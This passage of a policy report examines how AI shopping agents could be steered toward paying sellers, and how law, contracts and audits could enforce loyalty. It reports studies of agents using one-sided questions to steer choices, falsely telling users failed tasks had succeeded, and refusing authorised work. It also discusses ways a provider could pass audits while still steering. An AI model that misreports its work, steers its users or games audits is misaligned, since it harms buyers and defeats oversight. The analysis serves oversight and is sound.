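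The FTC would enforce the law and count each affected user as a separate violation when setting fines, so a practice that costs many people only $25 each could still lead to a large fine. Providers would have to take reasonable measures to keep their agents loyal, and would be liable for a pattern of violations rather than for every lapse. Goodman worries about the regulator's independence, since the Supreme Court held in 2026 that the president may dismiss the heads of independent agencies. A registration requirement would let a politicised FTC influence who may offer an agent.

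It is unclear how far the bill would cover a platform's own agent. Goodman reads it as requiring Amazon to make Alexa serve the consumer's interests. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a law firm, says the bill is premised on consumers getting their agents from third parties. The draft lets the FTC write special terms for agents that platforms provide. But providers register to use an interface built for outsiders. Amazon's own agent may not need that interface, and Amazon could describe its assistant as a feature of the store rather than the customer's representative. Congress should settle this in the text, because a platform's own agent has the clearest conflict of interest. The duties would not apply at all to an agent on the website of a shop below the 50-million threshold.

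Warner introduced the bill in the Senate on 21 July 2026 as S. 5051, without co-sponsors. His office describes it in *Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda* (2026) as requiring agents to act in users' best interests. It is pending before the Senate commerce committee and will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine points out that the bill does not specify who pays when an agent makes an unauthorised purchase, or when an agent can legally bind its user. It also does not address agents that control the user's own browser, as Perplexity's does.

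The Open Markets Institute's *Who Do AI Agents Work For?* summarises a report by Sally Hubbard, a senior fellow at the institute, which campaigns against monopolies. Hubbard wants traditional fiduciary duties for AI agents that do the work of human agents, as well as audits, stronger competition and protection against surveillance. For data, Hubbard would start from the protections corporate customers of AI agents already get. The institute also says the choice is to ensure either that agents work for users or that users understand when an agent works for a corporation. The second is a far weaker demand, and in the e-book experiment a warning and labels did not clearly stop people from following a persuasive chatbot.

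### What existing law already covers

The FTC can already act against unfair or deceptive practices. In 2024 it used this power against several companies that exaggerated what their AI could do, including DoNotPay, which had advertised an AI lawyer. Genasci Smith and colleagues note that such cases concern marketing claims rather than conflicts of interest. The FTC could fairly easily bring a deception case against a company that promised to find "the best price for you" and then bought at $450 when a lower price was available, but it would have a harder case if the company had promised only "help with shopping".

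The FTC would then have to show unfairness, which means substantial harm that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits. Small losses to many people can count as substantial, and consumers cannot reasonably avoid an overcharge they cannot see. The provider would reply that its free agent saves people time worth more than $25. It might win if the agent is compared with having no agent, but the FTC could answer that the agent would save as much time without steering.

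The FTC's endorsement guidelines require people who recommend a product to disclose connections that might affect how much weight the recommendation deserves. Genasci Smith and colleagues think the guidelines should in theory apply to AI agents, but they are unsure whether regulators will enforce them, especially when an agent acts without involving the consumer. If the agent just places an order, there may be no recommendation to attach a disclosure to.

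The European Union's Digital Markets Act bars designated platforms from ranking their own products and services above similar ones from other firms. Its definition of ranking extends to virtual assistants and to cases where the user sees only one result, so being an AI agent would not in itself exempt a service. But the ban covers only services that the European Commission has designated, and only favouritism towards the platform's own offerings. If an outside seller pays to promote the $450 purchase, the ban does not apply. Goodman notes that the Act's separate rules requiring platforms to work with other companies' products have been hard to enforce against Meta and Apple.

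Europe may adopt further rules. The European Law Institute, a private body, has drafted model rules on digital assistants in consumer contracts, which would not be binding unless a legislature adopted them. In 2025 the European Commission consulted the public on a Digital Fairness Act aimed at manipulative online design.

British law may come closest to covering purchases made through an agent that the seller has secretly paid. The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 bans unfair commercial practices, and the law firm CMS argues in *AI shopping agents* that this covers how a provider designs and runs its agent. CMS's examples include a consumer who authorises a purchase without being told that the seller has paid the agent to promote the product. The practice is misleading if it leads the average consumer to a decision they would not otherwise have made.

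CMS is much less certain about an agent that buys without asking. For example, a user might tell it to buy a blue XL T-shirt from any shop for between £30 and £40, and approve nothing further. British rules on what a buyer must be told before ordering are written for a person who reads the details and presses a button. CMS suggests that giving the details to the consumer's personal agent instead might be acceptable. That would make sense if the agent were the buyer's own, but if the seller had supplied it, the seller would be giving the details to its own software.

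The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) published guidance for businesses, *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents*, on 9 March 2026. A business is responsible for what its agent does even if another company designed or provided it, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026). RPC's *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) adds that the guidance is not binding, though the consumer law behind it applies to human and AI agents alike. The CMA can fine companies up to 10 per cent of their annual global turnover (Lewis Silkin, 2026).

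The guidance is mainly about businesses that use agents to deal with customers, for example to answer questions, process refunds or recommend products. It advises them to consider labelling an agent so that nobody mistakes it for a person. A shopper who reads that label learns that the agent is software, but not who pays for it.

### What a business buyer needs in its contract

A company buying for itself generally cannot rely on consumer law, so it has to secure a duty of loyalty by contract. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine advises companies to make their agent suppliers accept terms on security, logging, notice of incidents and liability. It also recommends giving agents no more access than they need and keeping meaningful human oversight. These terms deal better with accidents than with steering, because a supplier could keep perfect security logs while sending every order to the sellers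 that pay it.

The most direct protection would be a clause in which the provider agrees to act as the buyer's agent in the legal sense. A company, unlike software, can consent to this role, and if the buyer also keeps control over the work, the duties in the Restatement should apply. If the provider refuses, as many would, the buyer could ask for the main duties separately: no payments from sellers without written consent, no use of the buyer's budgets or price limits for anyone else's benefit, and notice before the provider takes on new sponsors or changes the instructions that govern the AI agent's choices.

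The contract should also require a record of rejected offers and a refund when the agent passes over a cheaper one that met the buyer's requirements. For the $450 purchase, the refund would be $25. If the seller paid a commission of 5 per cent, the provider earned $22.50 by steering, so a refund it always had to pay would make steering unprofitable. But if the buyer discovers only half of these purchases, the provider expects to refund $12.50 for each one and still comes out ahead. The penalty would then have to exceed $45 to deter it:

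minimum penalty = commission ÷ share of cases discovered

A large retailer could probably insist on such terms, as with minimum and maximum stocks in vendor-managed inventory. A café ordering coffee through its wholesaler's agent will more likely get the wholesaler's standard contract. In practice, it can protect itself by approving each order and occasionally asking another wholesaler for a price.

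### Shareholders, salespeople and the cost of loyalty

The idea of imposing fiduciary duties on technology companies is older than AI shopping agents. Goodman traces it to the legal scholars Jack Balkin and Jonathan Zittrain, who proposed that platforms should owe their users duties like those of doctors and lawyers. Lina Khan and David Pozen objected in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019) that these companies' directors already owe loyalty to shareholders. They argued that directors cannot be loyal to both shareholders and users if the company makes its money by exploiting users' data.

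Genasci Smith and colleagues reply that firms in healthcare and finance already manage this, since their duties to patients and clients exist alongside their duties to shareholders and sometimes override them. This seems a good legal answer, because directors have no duty to earn profits by breaking a statute. It is a weaker answer to the point about incentives, because a company that earns commission only from some sellers will still want to favour them and will look for ways that the statute does not quite forbid, as the American airlines did after the 1984 rules. A duty of loyalty would therefore work better with limits on how providers earn money, such as a rule that every seller pays the same commission rate.

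Another objection is that everyone knows a shop's assistant is a salesperson. Nobody expects Walmart's Sparky to recommend another supermarket, and a law requiring it to would be absurd. Agency law already allows for this by holding fiduciaries to stricter rules than strangers dealing at arm's length. In an example from the National Association of Realtors, a broker buys a house listed with the broker's own firm and immediately resells it at a profit, which a stranger may do but a fiduciary may not.

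It is hard to decide when a shop owes its customer a duty of loyalty, but the best place to draw the line is probably where the shop invites the customer to hand over a decision. If Sparky suggests charcoal, the shopper can ignore it. If a printer company's agent decides when to order ink and how much, the customer has entrusted it with that choice and should be able to expect that it won't order three cartridges when one would do. The agent need not search for other companies' ink unless it has offered to. The Stanford proposal fits this distinction because it covers only agents with delegated authority, and only within the scope of that authority.

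Users may also have to pay for loyal agents. Davis Wright Tremaine expects the duties in Warner's bill to push providers from advertising towards subscriptions or flat fees, and some people who would use a free agent will not pay for one. Suppose an agent makes ten purchases a year like the one at $450. The provider earns $225 in commissions, and the user pays $250 more than necessary. If a loyal agent charged a $225 subscription instead, its provider would earn the same amount and the user would be $25 better off.

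The user might still refuse to pay for a subscription, because they can see its price but not the overcharges, and people in Schleef's experiment were willing to pay far too little for unbiased advice. A ban on steering could therefore drive some useful agents off the market, even if buyers would have gained by paying for loyal ones. The risk is smaller if the law permits commissions that do not distort the choice, as Warner's draft appears to. The risk is probably greatest for people on low incomes, who may find a subscription hardest to afford.

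Finally, companies may object that AI agents are too complex for anyone to guarantee their loyalty. Owens and Law answer that this would be an argument against releasing the agents, not against regulating them. This answer works when a company has told its agent to favour a sponsor, because the company can remove the instruction. It is too strict if it means keeping an agent off the market until the agent never errs. A company can give honest instructions and still fail, as the results for GPT-5.1 in the flight experiment suggest. A duty to take reasonable measures, as in Warner's draft, would require that company to test the model and replace it if necessary, without making the company liable for every bad purchase.

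### Agents that buyers own

Governments could help buyers get their own agents instead of making the seller's agent loyal. Kapoor and colleagues argue for this in their paper on agent advocates. They think such agents will need openly available models, because a small company that builds on a closed model depends on a developer that may later become a competitor. They expect that Meta and Google won't want their open models used to take revenue from their platforms, and note that Chinese models must comply with Chinese government rules. They therefore want democratic governments to fund public models, and affordable computing power for users who cannot run a capable agent on their own device.

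They also want regulators to stop platforms from blocking outside agents, and perhaps to require an interface for authorised agents. Few people would build their own agent, but small companies could then build agents for them. With enough such agents in use, buyers and sellers could sometimes deal directly and avoid the platform's commission.

Kapoor and colleagues concede that nobody has fully solved the technical problem of keeping an agent loyal to its user. They accept that many people may prefer a platform's agent for its convenience, and that earlier attempts to decentralise the internet often failed. They think agents have better prospects because an agent can work across several platforms, so its user does not have to persuade everyone else to switch at the same time, whereas a new social network is of little use until other people join.

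The most serious difficulty with agent advocates is that a company selling them may begin with subscriptions and later find that sellers will pay more than users do. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge this risk. Public models would not remove it, because a company can add a sponsor's instructions to any model. A buyer who relies on someone else to run the agent therefore needs to be owed a duty of loyalty, as well as having the freedom to choose. Only a buyer who controls both the software and its instructions can do without that duty, and hardly anyone has the skill or patience to run an agent that way.

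Warner's draft would give advocates the access they need, but its definition of a provider oddly includes people who operate an agent solely for their own use, even though their agents are the most independent. A person who built a shopping agent at home would have to register with the FTC before using it on Amazon through the new interface, and would then owe themselves a duty of loyalty.

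## Audits of seller-supplied agents

A duty of loyalty protects buyers only if someone can detect when an agent breaches it. Reading the agent's conversation with the buyer is the obvious check, but it can miss a breach because a disloyal agent can leave a transcript with nothing wrong in it. Jiapeng Li demonstrates this with two pairs of headphones in *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel*.

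The two headphones, A and B, are priced at 103 and 114. Both score 6 out of 10 for battery life. B scores higher for comfort (10 against 4), and A scores higher (9 against 4) for a quality the paper doesn't name, which might be sound. The agent asks whether comfort or battery life matters more and never mentions sound.

Suppose one shopper gives sound a weight of 68 per cent, comfort 22 and battery life 10, and another shopper swaps the first two weights. Both honestly answer "comfort", and the agent recommends B to both. The value of a product to a shopper is its weighted score, less a small deduction if it costs more than the other. For the shopper who cares most about comfort:

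value of B = 0.22 × 0.4 + 0.68 × 1.0 + 0.10 × 0.6 − 11 ÷ 400 ≈ 0.801

| Shopper | Value of A | Value of B (recommended) |
|---|---|---|
| Cares most about comfort | 0.530 | 0.801 |
| Cares most about sound | 0.760 | 0.525 |

The two transcripts are identical, even though B is the right choice for only one of the two shoppers. An auditor would find a question that looks fair, an honest answer, and a recommendation that follows from that answer.

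Li then tested whether an AI model would steer shoppers this way. One session of GPT-6 Sol wrote the question, and a second session, which did not know who the sponsor was, made the recommendation. Across 40 test cases, the second session chose the sponsored product 40 per cent of the time after a neutral question. The share was the same when the first session was told that the platform would gain from selling that product. It rose to 70 per cent when the first session was told to ask about the sponsored product's strength and omit its rival's. The one-sided questions made the choice worse for the shopper in 12 cases and better in none.

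Another model judged 20 of the one-sided conversations. It rated all 20 recommendations as consistent with the shopper's answer, although five were clearly worse than the best option. It also judged that the agent's question did not cover the main trade-off in any of the 20. Auditors should therefore examine an agent's questions at least as closely as its recommendations. They could also ask the shopper a second, neutral question, which removed nearly all of the loss in Li's test.

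The experiment is small and synthetic. Li invented the shoppers, and every case uses the same template of two products with opposite strengths. Only an explicit order to omit the rival's strength did any harm, but 40 cases are too few to show that the milder instruction is harmless. An instruction that changed one choice in twenty would still leave all 40 unchanged about 13 per cent of the time.

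### The paired test

A paired test avoids the problem with transcripts because the auditor does not need to know what any shopper really wants. It works like this:

1. The auditor writes requests that real buyers might make and fixes everything else the agent will see, including the products, prices, reviews and the user's history.
2. Before starting, the auditor decides what to count, such as how often the agent buys product B, and how many runs to make.
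3. The agent handles each request twice, once with B's seller paying a commission and once without. Each run uses a fresh account, because many agents remember earlier sessions.
4. The auditor shuffles the order of the runs and the position of the products.
5. The auditor compares how often the agent bought B with and without the commission, and also which questions it asked.

The fourth step can hide a fault as well as prevent one. If B comes first in half the runs, an agent that always takes the first of two products will choose B half the time and appear to have no preference. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, warn that this can happen in any test based on choices. The auditor should therefore also report results separately for each position.

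The number of runs depends mostly on how small an effect the auditor wants to detect. If p₁ is the share of sponsored choices without the commission and p₂ the share with it, then

runs in each arm = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The two arms are the runs with the commission and the runs without it. The figure 7.85 corresponds to a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm and an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect. For a rise from 40 to 50 per cent, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.49 ÷ 0.01, or about 385 runs in each arm.

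| Sponsored choices rise from 40% to | Runs needed in each arm |
|---|---|
| 70% | 40 |
| 50% | 385 |
| 45% | 1,531 |
| 41% | about 37,800 |

The formula treats all the runs as independent, and using the same requests in both arms usually reduces the number of runs needed somewhat. The 100 trials per combination in the flight experiment are enough, by the same formula, to reliably detect a rise of about 20 points.

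The last row should worry buyers because an auditor with a modest budget is very unlikely to catch a provider that steers one purchase in a hundred. If that provider handles a million purchases a year and each steered buyer loses $25, buyers lose $250,000 a year.

Counting choices also does little to distinguish between strong effects. Buecheler and colleagues put two matched products side by side, added a selling phrase to one, and raised its price until the AI model chose it only half the time. Six kinds of wording each won at least 95 per cent of choices at equal prices, but the price increase needed to cancel their advantage ranged from 1.6 per cent for the weakest to 21.4 per cent for the strongest. An auditor could measure the effect of a commission in the same way. If it matched the strongest wording, the agent would still buy from its sponsor half the time at about $516 when the same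 item was on sale elsewhere for $425. A price difference is more useful to a court than a percentage of choices, but measuring it took 1,152 runs for each phrase.

Outsiders cannot switch off a real commission, but when a seller joins or leaves a commission scheme, they could compare the agent's choices before and after, using sellers whose terms did not change as a control. An auditor could also list its own product, pay to sponsor it in randomly chosen weeks, and regularly ask the agent for that kind of product. This test would not need the provider's help, but it would not reveal a private deal between the provider and one large seller.

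### Agents that change

A test result applies only to the agent as it was on the day of the test, and only to the type of user tested. Many models in the flight experiment treated richer and poorer users differently, so an auditor needs accounts with varied histories. If the auditor tests four types of user and repeats the test after each monthly update, detecting a 10-point rise would take 36,960 runs a year (385 runs × 2 arms × 4 user types × 12 updates). Alternating between the two arms, instead of finishing one first, at least ensures that an unannounced update affects both.

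Maier and colleagues fixed their random seed and the number of trials in advance and stored every reply. Others can rescore stored replies if the judge proves faulty, as the judge in this study did at first. It is harder to fix the seed for an agent that someone else runs, and Li could not fix the randomness of the commercial models in the headphone test.

A provider might also recognise test accounts, perhaps because they never pay for anything, and serve them honestly. Recordings from real customers, like those used in the study of Amazon's search ranking, are less vulnerable to this, but they don't let an auditor change one thing at a time.

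### Logs, second agents and spending limits

Buyers and regulators have other checks, and a provider could satisfy each one while still steering:

| Check | What it can reveal | Who must cooperate | How a provider could comply and still steer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log of options, questions and payments | Rejected offers, one-sided questions, commissions | The provider | Not search where the cheaper offer is |
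| Second agent, chosen by the buyer | A better offer elsewhere | The shops it visits | Favour goods that are hard to compare |
| Spending limits and return rights | Very little, though they cap the loss | The seller, and ideally the buyer's bank | Overcharge within the limit |
| Verified identity and authority | Who runs the agent and what it may do | Providers and shops | Steer within that authority |
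| Public registry | Which providers have accepted the rules | Providers and a regulator | Register and steer |
| Incident reports | Errors and large losses | The provider | Treat small overcharges as ordinary service |

Of these, only a log could show both the $425 offer and the deal that explains why the agent passed it over. Logs from many buyers could also reveal steering that isn't visible in a single transcript. For example, an agent might ask about comfort whenever B's seller is paying and about sound whenever A's seller is, even though each conversation looks fine on its own.

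An agent's own account of what it did is not sufficient evidence for an audit. Liu (2026), in *SovereignPA-Bench*, asked agents to cancel subscriptions on a mock website that put obstacles in their way. In 184 of the 440 failed attempts, the agent told the user it had succeeded. *AgentDecept* (2026) shows how a tester can check such claims. In one task, the user asks an agent to move every item rated below 4.2 from an Amazon cart to a wish list, and one of the items is a sponsored umbrella rated 4.0. The tester compares the rating, the final contents of the cart and the agent's report. This is easy because the user gave a number, whereas a request for "comfortable headphones" would give the tester much less to check.

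A provider could keep the $425 offer out of the log by never searching for it, so the log would have to record each search and everything it returned. An auditor should also compare the payments with the sellers' own accounts, since a provider could record a commission as a marketing fee.

Checking the seller's agent with a second agent requires less trust in the provider. The buyer should give the second agent the original request without revealing what the first chose, and need not check every purchase. If the first agent makes the buyer overpay every time, one check will probably expose it. If it does so on one purchase in ten, checking two of the ten at random has only a 20 per cent chance of including that one. A disagreement doesn't prove disloyalty, because honest agents can weigh price and delivery time differently. Both agents may also choose the same wrong product if they rely on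 the same "Overall Pick" badge.

Spending limits, like the stock bands in vendor-managed inventory, prevent the worst outcomes but do not show whether the agent is loyal. A limit of $430 would have stopped the $450 purchase, but a buyer who knew to set it would have had little need for the agent's help with the price. Setting a limit with a bank or card company is also safer than setting it in the seller's agent, because the bank or card company can refuse a payment without telling the seller the limit.

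The law on returns mostly helps with mistakes. Greenwood (2026), in *Loyal Agent Evals*, cites the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, an American model law that may let a buyer undo an erroneous electronic purchase if the software offered no chance to correct the error. This might help the buyer of the $31.43 eggs, but it would not cover a deliberate purchase at $450, because that is not an error.

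### Identity, registries and incident reports

When an agent logs in with its user's password, a shop's records cannot show whether the user or the agent acted, so an investigator may be unable to tell who was responsible for an unauthorised purchase. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which works on standards for online identity, compares this kind of login to giving another person your password.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February 2026 (National Law Review, *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative*, 2026). *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a concept paper by Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), proposes a project to apply existing identity standards to agents. The standards would link each agent to a user, limit what it may do and log its actions. Booth, Fisher and colleagues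 ask how to make these logs tamper-proof but do not yet give an answer. The project would focus on agents that companies use internally and leave external agents from untrusted sources for later, so its first results may do little for marketplace shoppers.

NIST received more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), and the demonstration project was still at the planning stage in November 2026. Genasci Smith and colleagues want a shop or bank to be able to verify the user, the company controlling the agent and the scope of the agent's authority before accepting a request. The $450 purchase would pass all three checks, because the user did authorise that company's agent to spend up to $500. Verified identity would be more useful afterwards, when it could help a regulator connect thousands of similar purchases to one provider.

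Regulators could use a public registry to decide whom to inspect. Under the June draft from the Office of Senator Mark Warner, the FTC could let providers register by attesting to their own compliance. The FTC or a recognised certification body would then have 180 days to evaluate the registration. A certified provider would be presumed to be meeting its duties, and anyone accusing it of steering would have to rebut that presumption.

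The draft would require certification bodies to be independent, but its test for independence is weak. It excludes a body that gets most of its revenue from any single provider or platform. A body that got a third of its revenue from each of three providers would pass, even though all its revenue came from companies it certifies. Genasci Smith and colleagues point out that the draft also doesn't require registered providers to adopt NIST's standards once they exist. In July the Office of Senator Mark Warner (2026) described the plan as a registry of "trusted AI agents", and buyers could easily take that as a promise that the agents are loyal to them, which no one has tested.

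Genasci Smith and colleagues propose that deadlines for incident reports depend on severity, and give the booking of a costly partner hotel as an example of a reportable incident. The $25 overcharge would probably fall below any practical threshold. A regulator might learn more from reports by buyers and competing sellers, since it could look for many small complaints about the same agent. The draft would let users who notice an overcharge complain to the FTC.

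### Current tests of loyalty

Consumer Reports, an American non-profit that tests products, is working with Stanford's Digital Economy Lab on "loyalty by design". According to Consumer Reports' *Reflections from the Conference Board AI Leadership Summit*, the work covers how agents should disclose incentives and manage conflicts, and how to evaluate them against measurable results for consumers. Its plans include testing benchmarks for the duty of loyalty, and Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Loyal Agents* lists agent ratings as part of the project. Ratings could help buyers who would never read a log. However, Consumer Reports would be rating competitors to its own AI shopping adviser, AskCR, which it says is free of commercial influence.

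Greenwood's evaluation, which Stanford's Loyal Agents Initiative commissioned, is further along. It gives a model a written contract listing its duties to the user and then tests it in 47 scenarios. In one, the user wants a television for under $800 and the agent earns a 3 per cent commission on certain sales. GPT-4o mini, an old and small model, passed 33 of 40 consumer scenarios and all 7 business ones. Most of its failures were refusals to do things the user had authorised.

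Only three of the scenarios tested whether a commission influenced the agent. The model passed all three, but an agent influenced by commissions half the time would also pass all three one time in eight. An earlier version of the software had recorded passes in scenarios that contained no commission. Greenwood corrected this and reports the result as a baseline for the method, not as proof that any shop's agent is loyal.

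*SovereignPA-Bench* is a better template for an audit. Liu wrote 192 situations in which an agent books or buys something, and ran each one as a control and in nine variants, each of which changed one factor. To succeed, an agent had to make the right purchase, protect the user's data, stay within its authority and report truthfully. Seventeen open-weight models succeeded in 2 to 82 per cent of the test cases, while a simple program with fixed rules succeeded in all of them.

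Moving a more expensive product to the top and labelling it "Sponsored" and "Best match for you" raised its share of bookings only from 11 to 12 per cent. This may be because the user had told the agent to take the cheapest option that met the requirements, though Liu did not test other instructions. Adding two unnecessary "recommended" fields to a form had a much larger effect. The agent gave away details the service didn't need in 58 per cent of cases, up from 2.4 per cent.

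*CAVEAT* (2026) tests agents in mock marketplaces that steer them with true but selectively presented information. According to Liu, the agents chose the best product far less often once the steering began, so the finding that the sponsored label had little effect may not hold elsewhere.

Other benchmarks test whether agents protect their users from a counterparty. *Loyal Agents* (2026) uses 10,298 examples and finds that general ability does not guarantee loyalty. But training small models against a simulated opponent reduced leaks of useful information by 31 to 44 percentage points. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) tested two remedies, and both reduced leaks only by making agents refuse more of their own user's reasonable requests.

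All these benchmarks test whether an agent resists outside pressure or keeps to duties that its instructions spell out. This is a limitation when the seller supplies the agent, because a provider could submit its model with honest instructions, earn a high score, and then add a sponsor's instructions for real customers. Raters should therefore test the product that buyers use, and obtain it the way an ordinary customer would.

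### Who would pay

Suppose an audit costs $50,000 and would save each buyer $25 a year. No buyer would pay for it alone. If 2,000 buyers split the cost, they would break even in a year, but buyers who didn't contribute would benefit as much as those who did.

The provider could pay for an audit, but it would have reason to choose a lenient auditor. The seller offering $425 has a better motive, because it lost the sale. It could cut its price for a while and see whether its sales rise everywhere except through the agent. Like the snuff maker Conwood, it would be defending its own business, but it might exaggerate. Large companies can write audit rights into their contracts, but this helps consumers only if they get the same agent with the same instructions.

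Non-profits sometimes investigate companies. In late 2025, Groundwork Collaborative, Consumer Reports and More Perfect Union published an investigation into secret price experiments at Instacart, the grocery delivery company. Groundwork reports that the public reaction forced Instacart to end the experiments. The case is encouraging, but different prices for the same groceries are easier to demonstrate than an offer that an agent never showed anyone, and they probably make people angrier.

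A levy on providers would be a steadier source of money, as long as the regulator chose the auditor. A provider that handles a million purchases a year could cover the $50,000 with five cents from each. Buyers would presumably end up paying the levy, but they would save money overall if the audits prevented more than one $25 overcharge in every 500 purchases.
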